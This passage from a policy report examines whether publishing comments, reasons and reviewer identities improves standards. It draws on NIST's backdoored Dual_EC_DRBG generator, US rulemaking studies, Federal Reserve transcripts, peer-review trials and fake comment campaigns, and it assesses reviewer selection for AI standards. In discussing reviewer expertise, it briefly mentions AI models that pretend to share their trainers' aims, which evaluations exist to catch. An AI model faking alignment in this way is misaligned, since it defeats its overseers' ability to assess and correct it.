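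At NIST, most of the sample would fail the first question. At JTC 21, an outsider can't even draw the sample. CEN and CENELEC could ask an independent reviewer to draw and check it and publish only the percentages, which wouldn't reveal any names or draft text.

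## What does publishing comments and reasons gain, and what does it cost?

Publishing comments helps outsiders find mistakes in a draft and see whose requests changed it, but it doesn't make anyone fix the mistakes. The drawbacks come more from publishing names and discussions than from publishing the comments themselves.

Nearly all the evidence comes from cryptography, American regulation, central banking and scientific journals rather than AI. None of it compares AI standards written with and without a public record.

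### An error that survived public warnings

In June 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers, which computers use to make the secret keys that protect data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and intercepts other people's, designed one of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG. That method almost certainly contained a back door, a hidden way for the NSA to predict the numbers.

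*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) explains how the back door works. The random number generator keeps a secret number, s, and uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. In each round it multiplies Q by s to get the random output, and P by s to get the next secret. Multiplying is easy, but working backwards from the result to s is infeasible.

The designer could, however, have chosen the points so that P = dQ, and kept d. Anyone who knows d can multiply an output, sQ, by d. Since d × sQ = s × dQ = sP, the result gives the next secret, and from that every later number. The method discards a small part of each output, but an attacker can recover it in at most 65,536 guesses.

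Several people noticed problems long before NIST withdrew the method, though not all of them told the public.

| Date | What happened | Who could know at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. A colleague on the project replied that the NSA had rejected a safer way of choosing it and had forbidden him to discuss that publicly. | A few people |
| 2005 | Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the possible back door to the American committee working on a parallel standard. | Committee members |
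| March and May 2006 | Two academic papers showed that the output was biased, meaning not properly random. | Anyone who read the papers |
| June 2006 | NIST published the standard without correcting the bias. | Anyone |
| March 2007 | NIST changed the method in a way that made the back door easier to exploit. | Anyone who compared the versions |
| August 2007 | Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow described the back door at a conference. | Anyone |
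| September 2013 | Newspapers reported, from leaked documents, that the NSA had a programme to weaken standards. NIST advised against using the method within days. | Anyone |

The 2007 edit shows that a version history achieves little if nobody reads it. Both versions were public, but Lange noticed the change only in January 2014, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by the same researchers. Two other experts had already realised that the back door depended on this step, but they had not realised that NIST had added it later. A redline and a sentence of explanation would have drawn attention to the change.

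The collection of comments that NIST posted in 2014 was also incomplete. Both academic papers had missed NIST's deadline of 1 February 2006, but Bernstein and colleagues found that NIST acted on two other late comments, which arrived on 3 February and 31 March. The collection left out both papers and both of these comments. A journalist obtained the two comments separately.

ISO replaced most of a draft standard in response to a single comment. In 2003 an ISO committee received more than 150 comments on its draft random-number standard, most of them small corrections. The United States objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page alternative that included a method called Dual_EC_DRBG. ISO published a standard containing that method in 2005.

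### Would recorded reasons have stopped it?

After the leaks, NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate. The committee published reports from a panel of seven experts and minutes of their meetings in *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). NIST told the panel that it had kept the method because the Defense Department already used it and a back door seemed unlikely. It admitted asking "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one.

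If NIST had published those reasons in 2006, cryptographers could have answered them. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer on the panel, pointed out that two devices can work together even if they generate random numbers differently, so NIST could have allowed other points without disrupting existing equipment. Edward Felten of Princeton suggested that NIST could have chosen new points in a public ceremony, which would have ruled out a back door and taken little effort.

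A proper answer to the academic papers might have been enough by itself. The obvious way to reduce the bias was to discard more of each output, which would also have made the back door impractical to use. The NSA told NIST this wasn't necessary, and NIST accepted that. If NIST had been required to explain its refusal, it would have had to find a technical argument or admit it was relying on the NSA.

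But a short entry in a comment table could also have concealed the problem. NIST responded to the warning about a back door by adding instructions for generating other points, so it could have recorded the warning as "accepted in part". However, the standard advised users to keep the NSA's points, and a product had to use them to pass NIST's official tests. Someone would have had to read the testing rules to discover that the new instructions were almost worthless.

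The best evidence that reasons alone would not have worked comes from 2007. After the security expert Bruce Schneier warned readers of *Wired* not to use the method, NIST wrote to him that it would not withdraw the method because it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. Although the objection, the answer and the weakness of the answer were all public by then, the method stayed in the standard for more than six years.

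Many cryptographers stopped taking the method seriously, but software companies kept supplying it. NIST's testing programme had approved more than 50 products that included it. RSA Security made it the default in a widely used software library, and the NSA had reportedly paid the company $10 million to do so.

NIST also lacked people who could judge the replies, because it had no specialist in this branch of mathematics when it wrote the standard. In an internal draft, Kelsey wrote that he was "really blowing smoke here" and asked someone with more expertise to check his text. Published reasons would have helped outsiders challenge NIST, but NIST would still have needed the knowledge and independence to change its mind.

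Published reasons would probably have improved the chances of removing the method before June 2006, when few products depended on it. They would have helped more if NIST had also had to disclose that the NSA designed the method, since the standard named only two NIST employees as authors.

The case applies only partly to AI. Cryptographers could demonstrate the bias and the possible back door mathematically. A reviewer who thinks an AI safety test is too weak can rarely prove it, so a committee can more easily defend a poor answer to the reviewer's comment. But AI standards bodies also depend on experts with interests of their own, particularly those from AI companies, and may find it just as hard to reject their advice.

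### NIST's reform

NIST said it reviewed its procedures because of the concerns about Dual_EC_DRBG. According to the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, NIST acknowledged that the public record did not include all the NSA's feedback on its drafts. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, a member of the panel, found no clear record of how NIST had considered objections and reached decisions. NIST's own staff had difficulty reconstructing what had happened.

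The experts disagreed about how much to publish. Preneel wanted an individual decision on every comment and a public record of every contribution from the NSA. Ellen Richey of Visa asked NIST to record its decisions "at least internally". Lipner suggested tracking objections with the kind of software programmers use to track bugs, so that NIST couldn't issue a standard while an objection was still open.

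An internal record would have helped NIST's managers notice that the same objection kept coming up. But they trusted the NSA too, so they might have accepted the answers. Outsiders who didn't share that trust could have questioned those answers only if NIST had published the record.

NIST (2015) reported back to the committee on the recommendations. After two rounds of public comment, in 2014 and 2015, NIST finalised its new procedures in March 2016 as NIST IR 7977. In it, NIST (2016) promises to "track, post, and publicly respond to all comments" on its draft cryptographic standards and guidelines. It also promises to give a reason for every substantive change, even if no public comment requested it. Under that rule, NIST would have had to explain its March 2007 edit if it had first issued the edit as a draft.

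NIST makes exceptions to publication for information that the law protects, such as trade secrets and classified material. If such information affects a standard, NIST will try to publish a meaningful summary. If another agency designed a method, NIST will name that agency, but it may have to withhold the names of individual NSA employees. This is a sensible compromise, since readers mainly need to know that the NSA was involved.

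The rules require less of NIST when comments are made in private. NIST posts and answers comments that agencies send during a public comment period, but it promises only to "consider and acknowledge" those made at its monthly meetings with the NSA. An influential suggestion from those meetings might therefore appear in the record only as a general acknowledgement, although NIST would still have to explain any substantive change that resulted.

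NIST still asks for comments under NIST IR 7977, which covers only cryptography. In its 2025 notice *Recommendation for Key Management*, about two guides to handling secret keys, NIST promised to post the comments it received. If NIST IR 7977 had also covered the Generative AI Profile, NIST would have had to answer the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's request for a misalignment category. NIST has used this procedure for several years and could extend it to AI.

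### Whose comments change the text?

Researchers have used public comments to measure who influences American regulations. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence grew with businesses' share of the comments.

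The Center for American Progress reports that businesses sent more than 57% of the comments (roughly 970) and public interest groups sent 6% (roughly 100). A public record lets people find such an imbalance, but it didn't prevent this one. Business groups still had more influence, even though all these rules went through public comment.

The finding does not show that businesses persuaded agencies to make bad decisions, because a manufacturer may know more than a charity about what a rule would cost and may send better evidence. Researchers can compare a comment with the change that followed, but they can't easily tell whether the agency gave in to pressure or learned something from the comment.

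Other studies found that a wider range of commenters had influence. Yackee's *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* examined 1,444 comments from interest groups on 40 rules and concluded that comments often change the content of rules. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar said in a Niskanen Center interview, *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, that agencies were especially likely to respond to coalitions of different kinds of organisations. This suggests that a hospital asking for independent testing might do better if a patients' group and an insurer signed the same comment.

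Public comments don't record all the influence on a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, looked at more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office had reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during the review if interest groups had lobbied the office. Change was also more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. The researchers could study this because the office keeps a public log of its meetings with outsiders.

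Companies can also influence an agency before it proposes anything. Researchers usually compare the proposed rule with the final one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Business Intimidation in the Rulemaking Process*. If an agency proposes a weak rule to avoid a costly fight, they will find no change and miss the influence. They would also miss it if AI companies persuaded the drafters of a code at a workshop before the first draft came out.

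New software makes larger studies possible. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) ran plagiarism detection on comments from a representative sample of interest groups between 2000 and 2016 to measure how much of the groups' proposed language appeared in final rules. The method works well when an agency copies a whole paragraph, but it would probably miss a change from "should" to "shall" that a hospital persuaded a committee to make. It could also credit a group with wording that several others had suggested.

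Formal standards can provide similar data. ISO made the working documents for ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility, available on a public website. Balzarova and Castka (2012), in *Stakeholders' Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, used the comments to study how different groups tried to shape the text. ISO had organised the experts into categories such as industry, labour and consumers, which made the groups easier to compare. ISO 26000 is a useful precedent for JTC 21, whose comments outsiders can't see. It was unusual, though, because ISO deliberately involved a wide range of groups, and it contains guidance rather than requirements for certification.

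A researcher could already study NIST's Generative AI Profile this way, but not the EU's code of practice, because the comments on the code are confidential.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* explains that public comments can also support a court challenge to an American agency's decision. Critics of a voluntary AI framework don't have that option, but they could still use the record to persuade legislators or journalists.

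### Do people speak less freely?

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In 1993, members of the committee that sets interest rates learned that the bank had kept transcripts of their meetings for years. Most had assumed that nobody would ever read their exact words. The bank then agreed to publish the transcripts of past and future meetings, with a delay of about five years.

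Researchers could compare what people said when they thought they were speaking privately with what they said when they expected publication. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to identify the topics of each speech and compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers have more to gain or lose from their reputations.

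Transparency led the newcomers to prepare better and cite more figures when discussing the economy, but also to conform more and take less part in the back-and-forth over policy. The researchers estimated how much members influenced what others went on to discuss, and concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm from conformity. However, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals.

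Both studies concern one committee under one powerful chairman, Alan Greenspan, and the transcripts recorded everything its members said. A comment table, by contrast, contains written requests and considered answers. An engineer who would hesitate to criticise her employer's product in a meeting whose transcript will be published might not mind a table that records only the group's decision. The central bank evidence is therefore a good reason to be cautious about publishing transcripts of standards meetings, but a much weaker reason to withhold comments and dispositions.

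A standards body could reduce the cost to candour in two ways:

- **Delayed release.** The body could publish discussions after several years, as the Federal Reserve does. This suits historians and may help reviewers of a standard that changes every five years. It would be almost useless for a document like Anthropic's safety policy, which went through five versions between February and July 2026. Nor did a five-year delay stop central bankers from changing how they spoke.
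- **Unattributed comments.** The body could publish each argument without naming the person who made it, as W3C does with its council's discussions. Members could speak more freely, but outsiders couldn't check whether the experts from AI companies had all opposed a requirement. Giving the type of organisation would restore some of that information.

The NSA case suggests a limit to anonymity. The public would have learned little from the names of junior employees, but the name of the agency was essential. When a commenter represents an organisation with a stake in the result, there is a strong case for naming the organisation even if the individual remains anonymous.

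### Do people still review, and review well?

Medical and scientific journals have tested the effects of naming reviewers or publishing their reports. The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, ran two randomised trials.

| Study | What the journal changed | Effect on willingness | Effect on the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) | Told authors the names of some reviewers, chosen at random, for 125 papers | 35% of reviewers declined if authors would learn their names, against 23% of the others | No significant difference in quality, recommendations or time taken |
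| van Rooyen and colleagues (2010) | Told some reviewers that their signed reports might appear online | 55% of the people approached declined to take part | No important difference in quality, but reviewers spent about 25 minutes longer |
| Bravo and colleagues (2019) | Published reports at five journals, with names only if reviewers agreed | No significant effect after the researchers allowed for other factors | No significant effect on recommendations or time taken |

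The first trial, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, gives the clearest estimate of how much naming reviewers increases refusals to review. Because the reviewers to be named were chosen at random, the 12-point difference in refusals probably resulted from the naming. However, the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large.

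The 55% in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, the second trial, is harder to interpret. It covers everyone the *BMJ* approached, not just the group whose reviews might go online, so there is no comparable figure for people whose reviews would not go online. Some who declined may have been too busy or disliked taking part in a study.

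*The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals*, by Bravo and colleagues, is a much larger study, covering more than 18,000 reviews from 2010 to 2017. But it compares the journals before and after they began publishing reports instead of assigning papers at random. The share of invited reviewers who accepted fell from about 44% to 31%, though the researchers thought this decline might have begun before the change. Only 8% of reviewers agreed to sign their reports.

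Together, the three studies suggest that publication does little harm to the quality of reviews, and that reviewers worry more about being named than about having their reviews published. A standards body could therefore publish all comments but let individuals withhold their names. Preneel recommended that NIST consider anonymous comments. But readers would know less about anonymous commenters' interests, and one person could pose as several.

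A journal reviewer does the editor a favour and gains little if the authors follow the advice. A company or charity comments on a standard because it wants the text to change, so it has a stronger reason to take part even if its name becomes public. Several large AI companies commented publicly on NIST's Generative AI Profile.

AI companies may leave useful details out of their comments if competitors will read them. A company that knows an industry test misses a dangerous capability might not want to admit how it found out. The published comments on the profile can't show who stayed silent or what the commenters left out. The journal trials can't show this either, because scientists reviewing a paper rarely have products of their own to protect.

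### Fake and AI-written comments

Anyone who invites public comments may get more than they can read, many of them fake. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

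A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repeal, many in the names of real people who had never agreed to comment. A 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments opposing repeal under invented names.

Publishing the comments helped people discover the fraud. Some searched the website and found comments in their own names that they hadn't written. Jeff Kao (2017), a data scientist, downloaded the comments and found more than a million that seemed to come from one template, with words and phrases replaced by synonyms to make them look different. Outsiders couldn't have done this if the commission had released only a summary.

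AI makes the templates unnecessary. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019), Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, described submitting 1,001 computer-written comments, 55% of the total, to a government consultation on Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. When he asked people to tell the computer-written comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He then told the agency and withdrew the comments.

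Weiss used a language model from 2019, but the conclusion is stronger now because current models write far more convincingly and can raise a different technical objection in each comment. A committee that received 1,000 such comments and spent ten minutes on each would need about 167 hours. National standards bodies filter comments for ISO and CEN, which gives them some protection that NIST lacks.

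Large comment campaigns can raise questions about fairness even when they are genuine. *Public Pressure*, a study of mass comments to American agencies, argues that their effect on existing biases depends on who organises them. They can bring in people whom agencies usually ignore, or create a false impression that the public supports a powerful group. A companion chapter, *Policy Influence*, finds that coalitions do better when they recruit more members of Congress, but that legislators tend to side with business-led coalitions rather than the public interest groups that run most mass campaigns.

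Proposed remedies for flooding all have costs:

- **Grouped answers.** Answering each distinct argument once removes most of the benefit of sending copies, but it can hide differences between comments, and AI can generate new arguments as well as new wording.
- **Identity checks.** The body asks commenters to prove who they are. This would have stopped most of the net neutrality fakes, but it might also deter an employee who wants to report a problem with her company's AI system.
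- **Ignoring numbers.** The body judges comments only by their arguments. This suits technical questions, such as whether a test is repeatable. It works less well where the choice is partly political, since the number of people affected may then matter.

A comment written with AI can still be genuine. A small charity with no technical writer might use a chatbot to explain a real concern in the format that ISO requires. A ban on AI-written comments would hurt that charity and be almost impossible to enforce against a determined campaign of fake comments. It makes more sense to check that each comment comes from a real person or organisation.

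### Delay

Publishing and answering comments takes work, but there is limited evidence that such procedures cause long delays. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) tested the common claim that procedural requirements have severely slowed American rulemaking, and found that they did not generally prevent agencies from issuing rules promptly.

That result is an average, so a few controversial rules could still have been seriously delayed. Agencies may also have avoided writing some rules because they expected the procedure to be slow, and a study of completed rules would not include those. The AI standard EN 18286 came out earlier than forecast despite more than a thousand comments, but its committee did not have to prepare its answers for the public.

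A body in a hurry could publish a standard first and deal with the comments later, as CEN and CENELEC planned to do with their AI standards. But a mistake in a published standard can take years to undo. In 2006, NIST allowed six and a half weeks for comments on the standard that included the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and companies were still removing the generator from their products eight years later. For an urgent document, it may be better to answer the comments that allege serious errors before publication and the rest afterwards.

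### Sensitive details

Publishing some comments could do harm. A reviewer of a safety framework might explain how to get around a model's safeguards, or which step in making a biological weapon the tests overlook. This risk is a better reason for secrecy than the commercial interests that CEN and CENELEC cite, but it applies to only a small share of comments, and not to disputes over wording such as "should" or "shall".

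The usual remedy is to redact the dangerous passage and publish the rest, preferably with a summary such as "the commenter described a way to avoid the test, and we changed the test". Readers then know that the comment existed and had an effect. But they have to trust the people who wrote the summary, who may also have made the mistake that the comment pointed out.

The NSA's involvement in NIST's standard shows how secrecy can protect a flaw from scrutiny. The agency told the drafters that it had generated P and Q in "a secure, classified way". This discouraged questions about the origin of P and Q, which was what made the method dangerous. An independent expert with access to the sensitive material could check such claims and publish a conclusion without the details. METR did something similar when it reviewed confidential data for Anthropic's risk report. The public still has to trust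 the expert, but no longer has to rely solely on the organisation that wants to keep the secret.

### Reasons written for show

An official who has to publish a reason may choose the one that is easiest to defend. In its 2007 letter about Dual_EC_DRBG, for example, NIST wrote that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number. This was apparently true, but it did not explain why the method deserved a place in the standard.

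In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed psychology experiments on when having to justify a decision improves it. They concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to look for arguments for what they have already done.

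Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, often with students, and a standards editor usually knows what at least some of her audience thinks. Still, the experiments suggest that the timing of reasons matters. An editor who writes her reasons after the committee has voted will probably defend the vote. If she publishes a proposed answer while the text can still change, as W3C's groups are supposed to do, critics can point out a weak reason before anyone's reputation depends on it.

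An extra round of comments takes more time than publishing everything at the end, and it gives well-staffed organisations another chance to argue. The body could limit the extra round to rejected technical comments, where a bad reason does the most damage. But it would then get less criticism of the changes it had accepted, including any that a powerful commenter had requested for its own benefit.

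## How is reviewers' expertise established?

Most bodies that write AI standards and frameworks never test whether their reviewers know the subject. They accept a nomination or the reviewer's own word, or they choose people whose records look suitable. Researchers who study uncertain risks sometimes test their experts by asking them questions with known answers.

| Basis for treating someone as an expert | Example | What an outsider can check |
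|---|---|---|
| Nomination | National standards bodies send experts to JTC 21 | Almost nothing, because the membership list is confidential |
| The person's own declaration | Reviewers of IPCC reports | Names and comments, after publication |
| A selector's judgement | The AI Office chose the chairs of the EU's code of practice | The criteria and the records of those chosen, but not how the selector compared candidates |
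| Performance in a test | Calibration questions in Cooke's method | The scores, if the organisers publish them |

### Nomination to JTC 21

Experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, says a company can pay the body's membership fee and then ask for a place in the national delegation. *Bias baked in* (2025), a critical report on AI standards by Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes her calling this "a business-oriented model".

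JTC 21 has written a standard on the competence that AI ethicists need, but its own members need only a nomination from a national body. A nomination shows that the body was willing to send someone, but not whether that person understands machine learning, discrimination law or how a hospital is run. The committee's online platform lists only the nominating body, so it doesn't show members' expertise either.

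Members also have to know how to draft a standard. A specialist in discrimination law may struggle to write a requirement that a company can verify, while a longtime member of standards committees may know little about discrimination. In slides that the General Secretariat of the Council circulated, JTC 21's secretariat asked national bodies to support the many newcomers.

Nomination also favours people whose employers will pay for their time. Experts usually cover their own travel and hotel costs. ETUC, the trade union confederation, said in slides for a January event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026) that only "professional" standardisers could afford to take part. It added that it doesn't have 34 experts to argue its case, one for each of the national members that hold the votes.

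### Self-declaration at the IPCC

To review an IPCC report, people register and declare their own expertise. The panel wants wide participation, so it accepts almost anyone who can show some relevant qualification. A retired engineer or a researcher at a little-known university can comment without an institution's nomination.

Some reviewers will overrate their expertise, but the damage is limited because they have no vote. Answering a poor comment just takes up some of the authors' time. The same openness would be riskier in a JTC 21 working group, where any member can hold up consensus.

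The title of expert reviewer can still mislead the public. Someone who uses it in a newspaper article may appear to have the panel's endorsement, although the title shows only that the person registered.

### Selection of the code's chairs

The AI Office applied stricter conditions to the 13 chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the office selected them for their expertise, experience and independence, "including absence of financial interests". It also wanted a mix of genders and countries.

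The chairs' names are public, so anyone can look up their careers. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Outsiders can't tell how the AI Office weighed the criteria or whom it turned down. They also have to judge how much independence the financial test guarantees, since an academic with no shares in an AI company may still depend on one for access to its models.

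The AI Office made these checks only on the people who would write the text. The nearly 1,000 participants who commented on it mainly had to sign up. That seems sensible, since an unqualified drafter can do far more harm than an unqualified commenter.

### Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed criteria for choosing experts. They cover outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Section 3.6.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets three conditions:

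- **Expertise.** Reviewers need significant experience of testing AI models for dangerous abilities and tendencies. They should know how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims.
- **Candour.** They need a reason to be frank. Anthropic rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them.
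- **No conflicts of interest.** The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic. Nor may the individual reviewers or their superiors, who also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company.

Anthropic consults its board on the choice of reviewers and needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Reviewers receive a nearly complete report and have about 30 days to write a public commentary. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic handled the review.

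The condition on conflicts of interest is precise enough for an outsider to apply. The condition on candour is weaker because of the word "entirely". A consultancy that earned 90% of its income from AI companies would satisfy it despite having good reason to avoid offending them. Anthropic also makes the initial choice of reviewers, so the Trust's approval matters a great deal.

The most obvious possible example of Anthropic applying these criteria is METR's 2026 review of the automated research section of the company's Risk Report. METR specialises in testing AI models, and Anthropic's policy lets the company divide a report among reviewers with different expertise. METR was also willing to question Anthropic's conclusions publicly. But METR is a nonprofit that needs companies to give it access to their models, so it is still worth checking whether it meets the condition on candour. The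 review alone doesn't show that Anthropic applied each criterion.

Outside review is required only when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed information that matters to the assessment. The Trust can also request a review at any time. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the research threshold, so the required reviews should follow. But it based that decision on expected progress, so it could still dispute which report is the first to need one.

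### Testing experts with known answers

In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, set out a method for scoring experts. Organisers use it when they need numerical estimates and have little data. Alongside the questions they care about, they ask calibration questions, whose answers they know but the experts don't. For an AI framework, one might be how many of 500 dangerous requests a model refused in an unpublished test.

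Each expert gives three numbers per question. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If she judges her uncertainty well, the true values should fall into the ranges about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The method weights each expert by multiplying two scores, calibration and information. Calibration measures how well the true values match those percentages. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, because an answer like "between 0 and 500" can be correct but too vague to use. An expert whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

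Here are the results for three invented experts after ten calibration questions. The calibration scores are calculated from the counts, but the information scores are assumed.

| Expert | True values in each range | Calibration | Information | Product | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Bruno | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% (below a cut-off of 0.05) |
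| Clara | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 17% |

To calculate Anna's calibration, the organisers take the share of true values in each range, *s*, and the expected share, *p*, and add up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) for each range. Her two outer ranges together contribute 0.2 × ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.139, and her two inner ranges contribute 0.8 × ln(0.40/0.45), or −0.094. The sum is about 0.044, and multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives 0.89. A perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least that high about 83% of the time by chance (using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom), so Anna scores 0.83.

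Bruno gave the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting. But six of the ten true values fell outside his 90% ranges, when he should have expected about one, and a CV would not have revealed this. His result is very unlikely to be bad luck, but ten questions are too few to read much into the gap between Anna and Clara on calibration.

Cooke's method would suit questions such as how likely a model is to help an amateur make a weapon. It is less useful for most comments on a standard, since being good at estimating quantities doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether a provision should be a recommendation ("should") or a requirement ("shall"). Organisers would also need to write new test questions often, because facts about AI models go out of date quickly.

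A test closer to a reviewer's ordinary work would put deliberate errors in a draft and count how many she found.

### What do credentials guarantee?

The *BMJ* tested 607 of its own reviewers, as Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers on medical trials. They randomly assigned the reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same papers over the course of the study.

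| Paper | Average number of major errors found, out of nine | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| First, before any training | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 3.0 | 33% |

The average reviewer missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Reviewers most often noticed a flaw in how the trial had assigned patients to groups. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly poor at spotting errors about a study's context.

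Reviewers also differed widely. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of academic peer review, reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper, which is large compared with the average of 2.58. It also reports that between 418 and 522 of the 607 reviewers reviewed each paper, so some dropped out or skipped a paper.

Training helped only slightly. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites several other training schemes that had little effect, and a study in which reviewers got worse over time. It also cites a survey in which 68% of reviewers thought formal training would help. Standards bodies that offer new experts a short course shouldn't assume it will make them much better at finding faults, though it may well teach them the procedure.

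Seven years after the *BMJ* study, Alam and Patel acknowledged in their *BMC Medicine* editorial *Peer Review* (2015) that choosing reviewers by reputation and expertise rested on an untested belief, though they added that the method seemed to work. The *BMJ* study doesn't refute them, because it had no comparison group of people without credentials, who might have found even fewer errors. But it does show that a qualified reviewer raising no objections is weak evidence that a draft is sound.

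Several reviewers usually find more errors than one, but the gain is smaller when they miss the same things. If each independently finds 30% of the errors, five will find about 83% between them (1 − 0.7⁵). The fifth may add almost nothing, however, if they all have the same training and overlook the same kind of error. A committee of four engineers might therefore gain more by adding a lawyer or a nurse than by adding another engineer.

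### Who sits on JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that companies dominated JTC 21. Two months later, the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent members a questionnaire. The European Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. Each claim could be true of the data behind it, although the two seem to conflict.

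The campaigners identified 143 people, mainly by searching LinkedIn for those who said they belonged to the committee or whom colleagues described as members.

| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies account for 78 people, or 55% of the sample. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, wrote of "the 143 members taking part", which makes the sample sound like the whole committee. But the European Commission said at the time that more than 200 experts had registered, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300.

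Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledged that its list was incomplete but saw no reason to suspect bias in who reported their membership. There is some reason to suspect it, because a consultant can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little from doing so. But large companies may tell their staff to be discreet, so the direction of any bias is uncertain.

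The questionnaire has a similar weakness, because members chose whether to answer. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2025) explains that the task group wanted data on diversity in the working groups, and people who care about diversity may have been more likely to reply. For example, if 180 of 300 experts came from companies and consultancies, and 30% of them answered while 60% of the other 120 did, the task group would receive 54 replies from business and 72 from everyone else. Business would appear to make up 43% of the experts when its true share was 60%.

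The categories could explain the difference even if both samples were perfect. The campaigners counted consultants with companies, while the questionnaire had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant might reasonably have chosen even if most of her clients were AI companies. Moving seven of the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample into that category would reduce the business share to 71 of 143, slightly under half.

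The Commission has described the committee in both ways. In January 2025 it accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it had no official figures. By February 2026 it was citing the questionnaire. The membership may have changed after the first statement, but the questionnaire went out only two months later. Outsiders can't tell which description is right without knowing how many people replied, what definitions were used and who employs the people who didn't answer.

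The evidence is better for some of the national committees that decide how each country votes, because a few standards bodies publish who takes part, so the figures don't depend on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the AI committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands came from industry. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members in Britain. These three committees can't be taken as representative of all 34 national bodies.

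A headcount also shows little about who does the work. An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, found from interviews with JTC 21's experts that those from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money to take part.

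Organisations other than large technology companies also hold important roles. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. But Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they can help shape it beforehand.

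### Would conflict-of-interest rules exclude the people who know most?

The Commission rejected using the rules for its own expert groups as a model for JTC 21. Under those rules, experts would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which people from companies that sell AI systems couldn't do.

The objection has some merit. Barring company employees would remove 54 of the 143 people in the campaigners' sample, and a committee without any company employees might write requirements that nobody could meet.

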